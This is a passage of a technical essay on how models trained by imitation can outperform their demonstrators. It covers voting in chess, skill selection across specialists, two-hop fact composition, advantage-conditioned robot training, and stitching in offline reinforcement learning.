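They measured diversity by how evenly players' choices were spread over the legal moves in a position. The measure is the entropy of the recorded moves (the average of −log₂ p, where p is the share of players who chose the move) divided by log₂ of the number of legal moves. It is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. With 30 legal moves, the example of a best move at 40% and twelve others at 5% gives 0.64, and an even split between two moves gives 0.20. On average, diversity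 was highest in the games capped at 1000, lower in those capped at 1300 and lowest at 1500.

This fits the explanation, but it is weak evidence. There are only three datasets, and the measure works only for positions with more than 100 recorded moves. In a sample of a million games per dataset, between 2,681 and 3,169 positions qualified. Most were from openings and endgames, so the complicated middlegame positions where many blunders happen are largely missing. Entropy also can't distinguish positions where players make different mistakes from those where they choose among several good moves, and voting can correct mistakes only in the first kind.

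*UniMaia* (2026), which describes another model of human chess, independently supports the claim that weaker players are more varied. It reports that moves generally become easier to predict as players' ratings rise. But weaker players also make more mistakes for a model to remove, so it is hard to separate the effect of diversity from that of low skill. The same problem affects a simulation in which Zhang and colleagues trained a simple model on five artificial experts. Each expert used a randomly altered version of the correct rule, and the model beat the best of them when the alterations were large and the temperature was low. Larger alterations made the experts more diverse but also made each one less accurate.

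Another possibility is that the third model was too limited to play better. All three models ended up near 1500, which may be about the best a network of this size can do from text, without seeing the board. If the same network still reached only 1500 after training on much stronger players, the diversity of the data would probably not be the main problem.

An experiment by Zhang, Jacob and colleagues suggests that imitation itself becomes harder as players get stronger. Their model, Allie, learned from 91 million human games and takes the rating to imitate as an input. At temperature 1, Allie performed at 1134 against people rated about 1100, close to what the averaging theorem predicts. Against people rated about 2500, it performed at only 2136 while imitating players of that strength. Lowering the temperature to zero, so that it always took the most probable move, raised this to 2260,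 still about 240 points short. They concluded that matching experts requires search, which means looking ahead at possible continuations before choosing a move.

### Ordinary moves, improbable games

Near temperature 0, the model always plays the move it predicts its players would be most likely to make. This limits how far any single move can depart from the imitator. If that move has a probability of 0.4 at temperature 1, the density ratio is only 2.5, as in the earlier example of the middle path. With n legal moves, the most likely move has a probability of at least 1/n, so the ratio cannot exceed n.

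The limit is much looser for a whole game. If a player's favourite move always has a probability of 0.4, the player would choose it 40 times in a row with a probability of 0.4⁴⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁶. A model near temperature 0 does this in every game, so the density ratio for the complete sequence is about 10¹⁶ and the KL divergence is about 37 nats. Both figures are smaller in real games, which contain forced moves and obvious recaptures, but the ratio still multiplies with each uncertain move. Every move in a game can therefore be typical of a 1000-rated player even though such a player would almost never play the whole sequence.

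A perfect imitator near temperature 0 is exactly as good as a player who always makes the move that the players in its training data would most often choose. It would not play a brilliant move that only one player in a hundred would find if two would play the same ordinary move. More games from the same players would help it estimate the most popular move more accurately, but would not make that move any better. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as "just denoising of errors", not evidence of novel abstract reasoning.

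## One model trained on many specialists

A vote fails when most of the voters share a mistake, but an imitator can still learn the right answer if the few people who know it write most of the text on the subject. Lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do, so a model that continues legal text the way such text usually continues will mostly imitate lawyers. It doesn't need labels for who wrote each text, because the topic indicates what kind of person probably wrote it.

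Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection. They distinguish it from skill denoising, the vote that removes scattered errors, and skill generalisation, in which a model combines facts known to different people to answer a question that none of them could.

### A lawyer and a cryptographer

Suppose a lawyer gets 90% of legal questions right but only 30% of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60%.

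If a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions in their own field correctly and 30% in the other's, each scores 60% on a test split evenly between the two. If each also writes nine-tenths of the text on their own subject, a perfect imitator sampled at temperature 1 answers a legal question as the lawyer would 90% of the time and as the cryptographer would 10% of the time. It therefore gets 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84% of legal questions right, and the same share of cryptography questions. Its overall score is 24 points higher than either person's, although it is worse than each specialist in that specialist's own field.

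If both people write equally about everything, the imitator scores 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60% and the advantage disappears. If each writes mostly about the other's subject, it scores only 36%. The advantage also depends on a broad test. When 95% of the questions are legal, the lawyer scores 87%, while an imitator of people who write mostly about their own subjects still scores 84%.

Theorem 2.1 of Abreu and colleagues gives a condition for two experts, a and b. An imitator can outperform both only if, on average over the test questions, the expert who is better at a question has also written more of the text on it. Let r(a) and r(b) be the experts' expected rewards on question x, and let g(a|x) and g(b|x) be the probabilities that text about x comes from each of them. The condition is

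E[(r(a) − r(b)) × (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0,

where E is the average over the test questions. When the lawyer and the cryptographer keep mostly to their own subjects, the two brackets are 0.6 and 0.8 for a legal question and −0.6 and −0.8 for one about cryptography. The product is 0.48 either way, so the condition holds. When both write equally about everything, the second bracket is always 0 and the condition fails.

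The imitator's expected reward on a question is g(a|x) r(a) + g(b|x) r(b). It beats expert a only if the average of g(b|x) × (r(b) − r(a)) is positive, and it beats expert b only if the average of g(a|x) × (r(a) − r(b)) is positive. Adding these two conditions proves the theorem.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a sum can be positive when only one of its parts is. Selection gains nothing if one person is better at everything. Suppose a lawyer gets 90% of questions right and writes 80% of the text, while a student gets 50% right and writes the rest. They satisfy the condition, because 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, but the imitator gets 82%, which is worse than the lawyer.

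### Simulated experts with false beliefs

To test these ideas, Abreu and colleagues needed experts whose knowledge they could control. They built a knowledge graph, a network of entities linked by facts such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss". They took the structure from Wikidata, a public database, and had GPT-4o-mini invent new names for everything so that no model could already know the facts. The graph had about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts of 39 kinds.

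Each simulated expert had its own copy of the graph with some of the facts corrupted, so it might believe, for example, that Glimmerhold died in a different place. To write a paragraph, the expert picked an entity and stated its beliefs about it in sentences with a fixed pattern. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on these paragraphs, then asked it to complete the true facts.

In the denoising experiment, which produced the earlier result of over 80% accuracy from 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, every expert wrote about everything. In the selection experiment, the facts fell into 5,000 clusters, and each expert's accuracy varied by cluster. Each expert knew 1% of all the facts in one version and 10% in the other. A setting, α, controlled how closely experts kept to their own fields. An expert with accuracy s in a cluster wrote down a fact from it with probability αs + (1 − α). At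 α = 1, experts never wrote about clusters where they knew nothing. At α = 0.8, the lowest value tried, they wrote down 20% of the facts that came up in those clusters.

The model's accuracy was nearly perfect when there were enough experts and they kept to their fields, even if each expert knew only 1% of the facts. Accuracy fell as experts wrote more outside their fields.

Even a little of this writing can do harm, because outsiders outnumber specialists. Suppose one expert in a hundred knows a cluster perfectly and the other 99 know nothing about it. At α = 1, everything written about the cluster is true. At α = 0.8, the outsiders write about 20 sentences for every one by the specialist, so only 5% of the text is true. A model sampled near temperature 0 may still give the right answer if the outsiders' errors are scattered, but not if the outsiders share a misconception.

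Abreu and colleagues present selection as the remedy for shared misconceptions, but their experiment does not test this cleanly. The false beliefs appear to have been random here too, and the model answered at temperature 0, so voting probably accounts for part of its success.

### Breadth across expert examinations

The closest real test of selection is an exam on which every question has its own specialist. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects from nearly 1,000 experts. One question is about hummingbird tendons and another is about syllables in Biblical Hebrew. The organisers tried each question on several leading models and rejected any that the models could answer.

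Early scores were therefore very low. GPT-4o got 2.7%, and o3-mini got 13.4% on the questions without images. By June 2026, according to developers' figures collected by R&D World (2026), Claude Mythos 5 scored 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* page reports an independently measured score of 55.5% for the related model Claude Fable 5.

One person probably couldn't match this. Someone who correctly answered every question in ten of the hundred subjects, and no others, would score about 10% if the subjects had equal numbers of questions. The exam has more questions on mathematics than on other subjects, so a brilliant mathematician would do better, but probably still far below 59%.

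The score does not show that the models beat specialists in their own fields, since whoever contributed a question already knew the answer. It also reflects more than selection, because contributors had to avoid questions that a quick search would answer and could draw on unpublished research, so a model often has to work the answer out. The models' training also went well beyond imitation. Phan and colleagues write that a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on questions with definite answers, but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research on its own.

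### Questions that no single expert could answer

Selection does not help when nobody knows the answer. Suppose a country bans the export of software that uses encryption keys longer than 64 bits. A lawyer knows about the ban, and a cryptographer knows that a particular program uses 128-bit keys. Neither knows that exporting the program is illegal, but this follows from the two facts together.

For their generalisation experiment, Abreu and colleagues used two-step questions, such as who governs the place where Glimmerhold died. Each expert knew one cluster of facts and wrote nothing false. The training data contained 6 million paragraphs of single facts, plus up to 80,000 two-step facts for which a single expert knew both steps. In every test question, the two steps belonged to different experts. Because the task was harder, the researchers replaced GPT-2 with a 1-billion-parameter version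 of Llama 3.2.

The model got 34% of these questions right, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common answer of the right type. Its accuracy had risen steadily as the researchers added two-step examples. Rewriting the single-fact paragraphs in more varied language raised accuracy to 37%, while rewording the two-step examples had no effect.

Letting the model write the intermediate answer before the final one helped much more, raising accuracy to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that this technique, known as chain of thought, turns generalisation back into selection, because each written step is a question that some expert could answer.

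They also give an argument for why a model would learn to combine facts. A model could memorise every two-step fact separately, or it could store the single facts and look up two in a row. The second method is simpler once the two-step examples outnumber the single facts by enough to offset the fixed amount of complexity that chaining adds. A model biased towards simple solutions would then learn the second method, and would also get unseen combinations right.

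By this count, the model should have done much better. It trained on 80,000 two-step examples, compared with about 54,500 single facts that it had to learn anyway. It still answered only about a third of the test questions without written steps, so ordinary training evidently does not always find the simplest solution.

### Facts that models hold but fail to combine

Other researchers have found the same weakness. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) tested several recent models and confirmed that they can answer both parts of a question separately and still get the combined question wrong, a failure that an earlier team had named the compositionality gap. In the multilingual tests of *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026), this happened in up to 18% of cases.

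Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught models facts about fictional couples, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models, which included GPT-4o, then had to answer questions such as which city Russ's spouse was born in. They had already trained on questions like this about 450 other couples. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, even though they recalled the separate facts perfectly. They did well when they could write out the steps.

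The models could also answer immediately when the two facts had appeared in the same training document, or when one of them was a real fact from the original training. The first condition matters for combining specialists' knowledge, because facts from distant fields are among the least likely to appear in the same document.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced the problem inside a small network. A language model processes its input through layers in a fixed order. In this network, the lower layers worked out the intermediate answer (Hay, in the example above), and the upper layers then had to look up Hay's birthplace. But when the network was learning single facts, the lower layers did the lookup, so the upper layers learned only to pass the result on. They could look up a fact only if it had served as a second step during training. The failure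 went away when the researchers changed the design so that the input passed through the same layers twice.

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 100,000 invented people. The researchers added two-step statements about some of these people to the training data. Accuracy on new two-step questions about those people rose to as much as 76%. For people who had appeared only in single facts, it stayed at 1% to 2%, even in a model that recalled 97% of those facts. The researchers conclude that the models learned associations tied to particular people rather than a general method of combining facts, and they argue that larger models would not solve this.

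Larger models seem to be getting better at combining real facts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year you get by adding the atomic number of rubidium to 1900, and required an immediate answer. GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-step questions and 3.9% of three-step questions right. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34% when the prompt ended with the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler, and 46% and 18% without the filler. All the models were at or near chance on four-step questions. Greenblatt notes a small chance that Gemini was doing hidden reasoning, which would make its scores too high. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) also suggests that scale matters, since the ability only began to appear in its largest models, which had 8 billion parameters and were trained on a trillion tokens.

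These findings may be compatible with those of Karmim and colleagues. Nobel laureates and chemical elements appear in many combinations in ordinary text, whereas half of a new discovery may appear only in one obscure paper.

Models that write out their reasoning can avoid much of the problem when somebody asks the right question. But all these tests specify which links to follow. A person trying to discover something usually doesn't know which facts belong together, and even the 54,500 facts in the simulated graph form about 1.5 billion pairs. Writing out the steps helps only after the model has found a promising pair.

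Recent achievements do not settle how well models can combine knowledge from different fields. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. One person probably could not have done all of this, but each task might draw on only one field. The formalisation comes closest to combining two, because it takes both number theory and skill with proof-checking software. But it produced a computer-checked version of a known proof, not a new theorem. The black-hole results are new, but they may come more from training beyond imitation than from pooling human knowledge.

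### How far selection and composition can go

On any single question, selection cannot beat the best specialist, because the imitator's expected reward is a weighted average of the specialists' rewards. The probability it gives each answer is also a weighted average of theirs, so at temperature 1 a perfect imitator is never more likely to give an answer than the specialist most likely to give it. Lowering the temperature can make the model outperform a lawyer who makes random mistakes, but that improvement comes from voting.

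Composition has neither limit. Neither the lawyer nor the cryptographer would be likely to say that exporting the program is illegal, but a model that combined their knowledge could output that answer every time. Longer chains of inference can lead to conclusions far from anything anyone knows. In mathematics, for example, a few axioms imply theorems that nobody has thought of.

In practice, uncaught errors limit the length of the chain, as in any long text a model writes. Composition also needs the pieces to exist already. If a conclusion depends on a measurement nobody has made, and existing knowledge does not imply the result, someone has to make the measurement.

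## Robots trained to favour the better demonstrations

Pooling specialists works only if the people who know an answer also write most of the text about it. A designer who can tell good demonstrations from bad ones can instead train the imitator to favour the good ones. Robotics researchers particularly need to do this because robots usually learn from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot's arms remotely, and the recordings often contain hesitations, poor grasps and second attempts. *RePace* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) notes that robots can also inherit the slow pace of the people who controlled them.

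In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence introduced π∗0.6, a robot model that learns from demonstrations, human corrections and its own practice. It is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction as input and outputs movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) call the training method Recap.

### Marking actions as better or worse than usual

Recap first trains a second neural network, the value function, to estimate how well an attempt is going. People label each recorded attempt as a success or a failure. From the camera images and the instruction, the network learns to predict how many time steps remain until the robot finishes, with a large penalty for attempts that fail. The value V is the negative of this number, so higher is better.

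The next step is to compare the values before and after an action. The robot takes 50 steps a second. Suppose the network expects 400 more steps when the robot reaches for a sleeve, and 330 more steps one second later. The robot has used 50 steps to get 70 steps closer to the end, so it is 20 steps ahead of expectations. This difference is called the advantage:

advantage = V(one second later) − V(now) − 50 = −330 + 400 − 50 = 20.

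If the network had still expected 380 steps after that second, the advantage would have been −30. Physical Intelligence's blog post *π∗0.6* (2025) explains why this measure is more useful than blaming whatever the robot was doing when it failed. A robot that picks up an espresso machine's filter holder at the wrong angle fails only later, when it tries to insert the holder, but a good value function drops at the bad grasp.

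An action counts as positive if its advantage is above a threshold, which Amin and colleagues set separately for each task. About 30% of the demonstration data counted as positive in the initial training, and later about 40% of the data from the robot's own trials generally did. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow robot, they raised the threshold so that only about 10% of the data was positive.

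The policy then trains by imitation on all the data, good and bad. Its input includes an extra line of text, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", so it learns what the robot tends to do under each label. The researchers leave the line out 30% of the time, so the policy also learns what the data looks like overall. When the robot is deployed, the line is always "Advantage: positive".

Bayes' rule gives the effect on the probability of an action a:

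π(a | positive) = π(a) × P(positive | a) / P(positive).

Suppose 20% of the folds in the data are quick and 80% are slow, and that 80% of the quick folds and 30% of the slow ones are positive. Quick positive folds then make up 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of the data and slow positive folds 0.8 × 0.3 = 24%, so 40% of all folds are positive. A policy asked for a positive action therefore folds quickly 0.16 / 0.40 = 40% of the time, twice as often as in the data.

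Amin and colleagues can also amplify the mark's effect by raising the ratio π(a | positive) / π(a) to a power β. With β = 2, the quick fold's probability rises to 64%. They use this sparingly because high values of β can make the robot's movements too aggressive.

### Laundry, boxes and espresso

The robot, which has two arms with simple grippers, folded laundry, assembled cardboard boxes for a factory and made double espressos on a commercial machine. Each task had a time limit, from 200 seconds for an espresso to 600 for a box. Amin and colleagues measured success rate and throughput, the number of successful completions per hour.

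The most informative baseline is the same model after training on demonstrations of the task but before any practice. The final model had more than double this baseline's throughput on espresso and on the harder laundry task, which was tested with button-up shirts, and roughly half its failure rate on these tasks. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the harder laundry. It also did better than π0.6, an earlier model trained by ordinary imitation.

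These gains have several sources. All the robots began with human demonstrations, and most then learned from two further kinds of data:

| Task | Robot's own trials | Trials with human corrections | Throughput compared with demonstrations alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None | About 50% higher |
| Boxes | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | About doubled |
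| Harder laundry | 450 | 287 | More than doubled |
| Espresso | 414 | 429 | More than doubled |

In a correction, an expert takes control when the robot is making a mistake and shows it how to recover. Recap treats every correction as positive, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues say that corrections mainly fix large mistakes and are unlikely to improve subtler qualities such as speed. The T-shirt result involved no corrections, so it supports the idea that practice can improve speed. For espresso and the harder laundry, no experiment separates the effect of practice from that of corrections.

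Another test is harder to interpret. The robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position where the baseline often failed. After two rounds it succeeded 97% of the time. The paper's main text attributes this to reinforcement learning without corrections, but its appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same test.

Amin and colleagues did not measure the robot against its teleoperators. They say only that, on T-shirts, the robot's speed came so close to the expert's that corrections became hard to give. Physical Intelligence's post mentions that practice might eventually bring superhuman performance. So the evidence shows that π∗0.6 outperforms an imitator of its demonstrators, but not that it outperforms the demonstrators.

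Some robots have worked faster than expert teleoperators, at least on narrow tasks. *RL-100* (2025) reports that a robot trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning pushed a T-shaped block into place 20 times in the time it took an expert teleoperator to do so 17 times and a novice 13 times. In *RL Token* (2026), Xu, Springenberg and colleagues had a small network practise the most delicate part of a task for up to a few hours, while staying close to the movements that a larger model suggested. The robot then did one of the most dexterous parts faster than expert teleoperators. Outperforming a teleoperator is easier than outperforming a person using their own hands, though. Lee and colleagues speed up the recordings before training, which may let robots outpace their teleoperators without any practice.

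### Keeping or weighting the best demonstrations

A simpler method is to discard the worse demonstrations and imitate the rest. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested filters of varying strictness on a simulated arm that sweeps a block sideways. As the share of expert data in the kept examples rose from 23% to 84%, the success rate of plain imitation rose from 53% to 95%. For putting a lid on a box, success rose from 50% to 87% and then levelled off.

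Filtering out a bad demonstration can also discard good parts of it. Weighting keeps more of the data and makes the better parts count for more, but its results depend heavily on how good the weights are. Yang and colleagues tested a method that weights examples by how much they resemble an expert's. It succeeded more often than plain imitation of the expert data on the lid task (65% against 55%), but less often when a simulated hand had to move a ball (48% against 71%).

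In *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026) weighted short pieces of demonstrations by how much progress a value function predicted. On four tasks with a real robot arm, the average success rate was 41% without weights and 63% with weights from a value function like Recap's. Such a value function is based on the assumption that every successful demonstration progresses steadily, so it can miss a mistake that the person later fixed. Qin and colleagues labelled the moments when people began to retry, and trained the network to predict a value that falls before such a moment and recovers after it. This raised the average success rate to 80%.

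Recap keeps the bad examples but labels them, and Amin and colleagues argue that this makes better use of the data. When they trained a weighted version on the same T-shirt data, it had a reasonable success rate but was much slower than Recap. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the weighted version started from a model whose initial training had not included the labels.

*ROVE* (2026) describes a similar method for a humanoid robot and compares it with filtered imitation, using the same value function to judge the data for both. ROVE had the higher average success rate on two tasks, erasing a whiteboard and putting bread into a toaster. The paper attributes this to ROVE's use of negative examples. But ROVE also exaggerates the effect of the mark when it chooses movements, which filtered imitation cannot do, so it is unclear what caused the advantage. Over three rounds of practice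 and correction, ROVE's success rate rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard and from 57% to 87% on the toaster.

The same paper casts doubt on Recap's assumption that human corrections are always good. A person who takes over a humanoid robot mid-task needs time to adjust to its posture, and often hesitates or pulls the hand back. A robot trained to copy all the corrections learned to hesitate too, and did worse than one trained on demonstrations alone.

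Language models also learn from filtered demonstrations. After training a model to predict text, developers usually fine-tune it on selected examples. The model still learns by imitation at this stage, but it imitates better answers than the average text contains.

### When a good result is only luck

All these methods can go wrong when scores depend on chance. Suppose 100 demonstrators choose between a sure payment of 20 and a gamble that has a one-in-ten chance of paying 100 and otherwise pays nothing. The gamble is worth 10 on average. If 50 choose each option and five gamblers win, the group averages 15.

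Keeping the top 5% of scores leaves only the five winning gamblers. An imitator trained on them always gambles and averages 10, less than the demonstrators did. Keeping the top 10% adds five of the cautious people, so the imitator gambles half the time and averages 15. Keeping the top 55% leaves all 50 cautious people and the five winners, so the imitator gambles 9% of the time and averages about 19. In this case a stricter filter produces a worse imitator, and using a million demonstrations instead of a hundred would give the same result.

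*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) analyses a similar gamble for models that take a desired score as an input. It groups the recordings by what the agent did, using no information about how chance events turned out, and gives each recording its group's average score. Every gambler would then score 10 and every cautious person 20, so even a strict filter would keep the cautious people. On the number puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random, this method raised the best average result from 0.57 to 0.81 out of a possible 1.

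The averaging requires several attempts at the same choice. *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?* (2026) compares a slot machine that pays $50 one time in a hundred with one that always pays $1. It points out that a score computed only from a single payout and the policy's own probabilities cannot distinguish a breakthrough from a lucky draw.

Recap partly reduces the effect of luck, because its value function predicts an average over many attempts. In the practice rounds, an action's mark depends on what happens in the next second and on how attempts usually continue from there, so luck later in the attempt doesn't affect the mark. Luck within that second still does, for example if a shirt happens to land flat. Luck has more effect in the initial training, because it uses the actual length of the whole attempt.

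### Tasks that people cannot demonstrate

A filter that keeps only successful demonstrations has nothing to keep if nobody succeeds at the task. Song, Mittal and Jain (2026), in *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, studied three tasks at which human operators rarely or never succeeded: moving a plate of eight small tomatoes, passing a marker from one gripper to the other and standing it upright, and pouring wine into a glass. Operators using a virtual-reality headset succeeded once in ten attempts at the marker task and never in ten attempts at each of the other two.

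The operators could still explain what went wrong, for example that the plate tilted. In the researchers' system, GLIDE, an AI coding agent writes guardrails, short programs that adjust the operator's commands before they reach the robot. One guardrail keeps the two grippers level while they carry the plate. Another makes the gripper open slowly and withdraw straight up after placing the marker. The agent revised the programs after each round of ten attempts, using videos and records of the commands. Operators succeeded 70%, 90% and 90% of the time with the agent's best guardrails, compared with 20%, 60% and 60% with guardrails written by a human expert.

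The assisted attempts were in effect the joint work of a person and a program. Robots trained on them succeeded on their own 70%, 60% and 60% of the time with the guardrails on, and 0%, 40% and 40% with them off. With the guardrails on, the robots did far better than unaided people, but no better than people with the same assistance.

These robots had trained on failed attempts as well as successful ones. Robots trained only on the successes did worse with the guardrails on, at 60%, 50% and 40%. The differences are only one or two trials out of ten, but they fit the idea that a failed attempt can contain useful movements.

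### How far filtering can change behaviour

A filter can make a behaviour only so much more common. Suppose there are N demonstrations and a share p of them contain some behaviour, such as folding the left sleeve first. A designer keeps the best fraction q, which is qN demonstrations. At most pN of these can contain the behaviour, because no more exist, so its share among them is at most

pN / qN = p / q.

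A perfect imitator of the top fraction q of demonstrations, sampled at temperature 1, produces each behaviour as often as it appears in them. It is therefore at most 1/q times as likely as an imitator of all the data to produce any given behaviour, and its KL divergence from that imitator is at most ln(1/q). For the top tenth, these limits are a factor of ten and 2.3 nats.

Keeping the top tenth of demonstrations can make a behaviour at most ten times as common, whatever the score measures. If an accident happens in one demonstration in 10,000, this can raise it to at most one in 1,000, even if the score mistakenly rewards accidents. The limit also applies to good behaviour, so if one demonstrator in a hundred knows a clever trick, an imitator of the top tenth will use it at most 10% of the time.

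For weighted demonstrations, the corresponding limit is the largest weight divided by the average weight. Qin and colleagues use weights between 0 and 1 and give average progress a weight of 0.5, so no piece of a demonstration counts for much more than twice the average.

Recap's marks have a similar but looser limit. In Bayes' rule, P(positive | a) cannot exceed 1, so no action becomes more than 1/P(positive) times as likely. If 40% of the actions in a situation are positive, the limit is 2.5. But the threshold applies to the task as a whole, so in a difficult situation perhaps only 5% are positive, and the limit is 20. The ratios also multiply over a sequence of actions, as they do over a chess game. Ten independent choices with a limit of 2.5 each can make a whole sequence about 9,500 times as likely, partly because the robot can combine good moments from different attempts. Exaggerating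 the mark with β = 2 raises the limit of 2.5 per action to 6.25.

Once the data includes the robot's own trials, these limits no longer apply relative to people. In each round of training, the robot's behaviour can depart only so far from that round's data, but the data now includes what the robot did after earlier rounds. Suppose a movement appears in 1% of human demonstrations and becomes 2.5 times as likely in every round. If each round used only the robot's latest trials, the movement would appear in about 98% of them after five rounds. Amin and colleagues ran at most two rounds and kept the older data, which slows the change. Go programs and some language models, however, train on their own output for many rounds.

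The robot's errors and random variations can also produce movements that no demonstrator made. If one of these works well, training can make it common. Reweighting the human demonstrations could not do this, because the movement's probability among them was zero, and any finite multiple of zero is still zero. Amin and colleagues restart each round from the original pre-trained model to reduce drift, but the restarted model still learns from the robot's trials, so it is not limited to movements that people demonstrated.

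## Maze agents that join parts of different demonstrations

A learner that breaks demonstrations into single steps can sometimes produce a route that no demonstrator took, which is impossible by reweighting complete demonstrations. It can do this even without trials of its own, as in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed record of situations, actions and rewards. This suits tasks where new trials would be expensive or dangerous. *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines stitching as combining segments of different recorded attempts into new ones that the data does not contain. Researchers often study stitching in mazes, where it is easy to check whether a route is new.

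### One junction and three learners

Suppose a maze has two entrances, A and B, whose corridors meet at a junction, M. A left turn at M leads to a dead end, and a right turn leads to the goal, which earns a reward of 1. Of 100 recorded attempts, 50 start at A and turn left at M, and 50 start at B and turn right. None of the attempts from A reached the goal, and an agent that learns from these recordings must start at A.

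A perfect imitator that uses the whole history fails every time. Everyone who came to M from A turned left, so the imitator turns left with probability 1.

At M, an imitator that sees only its current position cannot tell which entrance it came from. Half of the people at M turned right, so it reaches the goal half the time. It does no better overall than the demonstrators, because it also succeeds only half the time from B, where they always succeeded. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) draws on a classic result that such an imitator visits each position as often overall as the demonstrators did, but can link starting points to goals that no single demonstrator linked.

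Keeping only the successful attempts does not help here, because it removes every record that starts at A and therefore all the evidence of how to get from A to M.

The third learner estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each position s. This is the total reward it can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. It computes the values with the Bellman update:

Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + max Q(s′, a′),

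where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next position, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. If chance affects the next position, the update averages over the possibilities. Suppose all values start at 0. The first round of updates raises Q(M, right) to 1 and leaves Q(M, left) at 0. In the second round, the step from A to M gets a value of 0 + max(1, 0) = 1. The learner now walks from A to M and turns right every time. It can do this because the update uses one step at a time, and the record of a right turn at M is equally useful whichever entrance the person came from.

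Joining parts of different demonstrations helps more on longer tasks. Suppose a route has ten stages, each with four ways through, one of them the fastest. Someone choosing at random would take the fastest complete route about once in a million attempts, but the demonstrations need to cover only 40 combinations of stage and choice to include every option. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) makes this argument about scheduling problems, where a dataset of practical size is unlikely to contain a complete optimal solution but may well contain its steps.

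### Asking for a high score

Return-conditioned models are imitators that take a score as an extra input. They are meant to get good behaviour from the records without passing values backwards. The best known is Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021, which uses the same kind of neural network as language models. It is trained to predict the recorded action from the history of an attempt and the total reward still to come. To use it, the designer sets the reward input to a high value.

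This resembles the "Advantage: positive" label in Recap, except that the score depends on the rest of the attempt. Bayes' rule applies in the same way, but the result is undefined for a score that never occurred. In the maze, nobody who started at A earned a reward of 1. A neural network given that reward as input still outputs an action, but whether the action is useful depends on how the network generalises.

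Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) tested this in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, using a point that moves around a walled area and earns reward only near a goal. In their easy dataset, some attempts began at the starting position and went to the top of the area. Others began on the left and went to the goal. To succeed from the starting position, a learner had to begin like the first group and then continue like the second.

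Decision Transformer failed completely. Its input included the whole history, and every recorded attempt that began the same way had continued to the top, so it went to the top too. A simpler return-conditioned model called RvS, which takes only the current position as input, did almost as well as the methods that learn values.

A harder dataset showed that RvS had not learned to stitch, as it had seemed to on the easier one. The harder dataset added a third group of attempts, which moved right from the starting position, and made that the most common first move. RvS now failed, like Decision Transformer, and did no better than plain imitation of the highest-scoring attempts. Brandfonbrener and colleagues concluded that RvS had defaulted to the demonstrators' usual behaviour when asked for a score that nobody had earned from the starting position. In the easier dataset, that behaviour happened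 to lead to a place where asking for the score did direct RvS to the goal. TD3+BC, one of the value-learning methods, also struggled with the harder dataset, probably partly because its imitation term pulled it towards the common first move.

The paper that introduced Decision Transformer had reported that it could stitch together parts of different demonstrations. Ghugare and colleagues found reason to doubt such results, because in the mazes of D4RL, then the standard benchmark, most test routes linked a start and a goal that already appeared together in a single demonstration. They collected new data in which each recorded agent stayed in its own region of the maze, then tested journeys between regions. Decision Transformer and RvS both struggled. Neither ten times as much data nor more layers helped Decision Transformer much.

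Changing the training examples worked better. Suppose one record contains a step from A towards M, and another passes near M and later reaches the goal. Ghugare and colleagues relabelled steps like the first one as steps towards the goal, which gave the imitator examples of journeys that nobody had made. This improved RvS on five of six maze tasks. The method needs a way to judge which positions are close together, and this can be difficult when the input is an image.

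Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) proposed a more elaborate remedy in *Free from Bellman Completeness*. They trained one network to predict what each action leads to and another to imitate the demonstrators from the current position alone. Running the two together produces simulated attempts. Half of those starting at A would turn right at M, following the route missing from the records. The researchers kept the simulated attempts that scored higher than any recorded one and trained a return-conditioned model on them.

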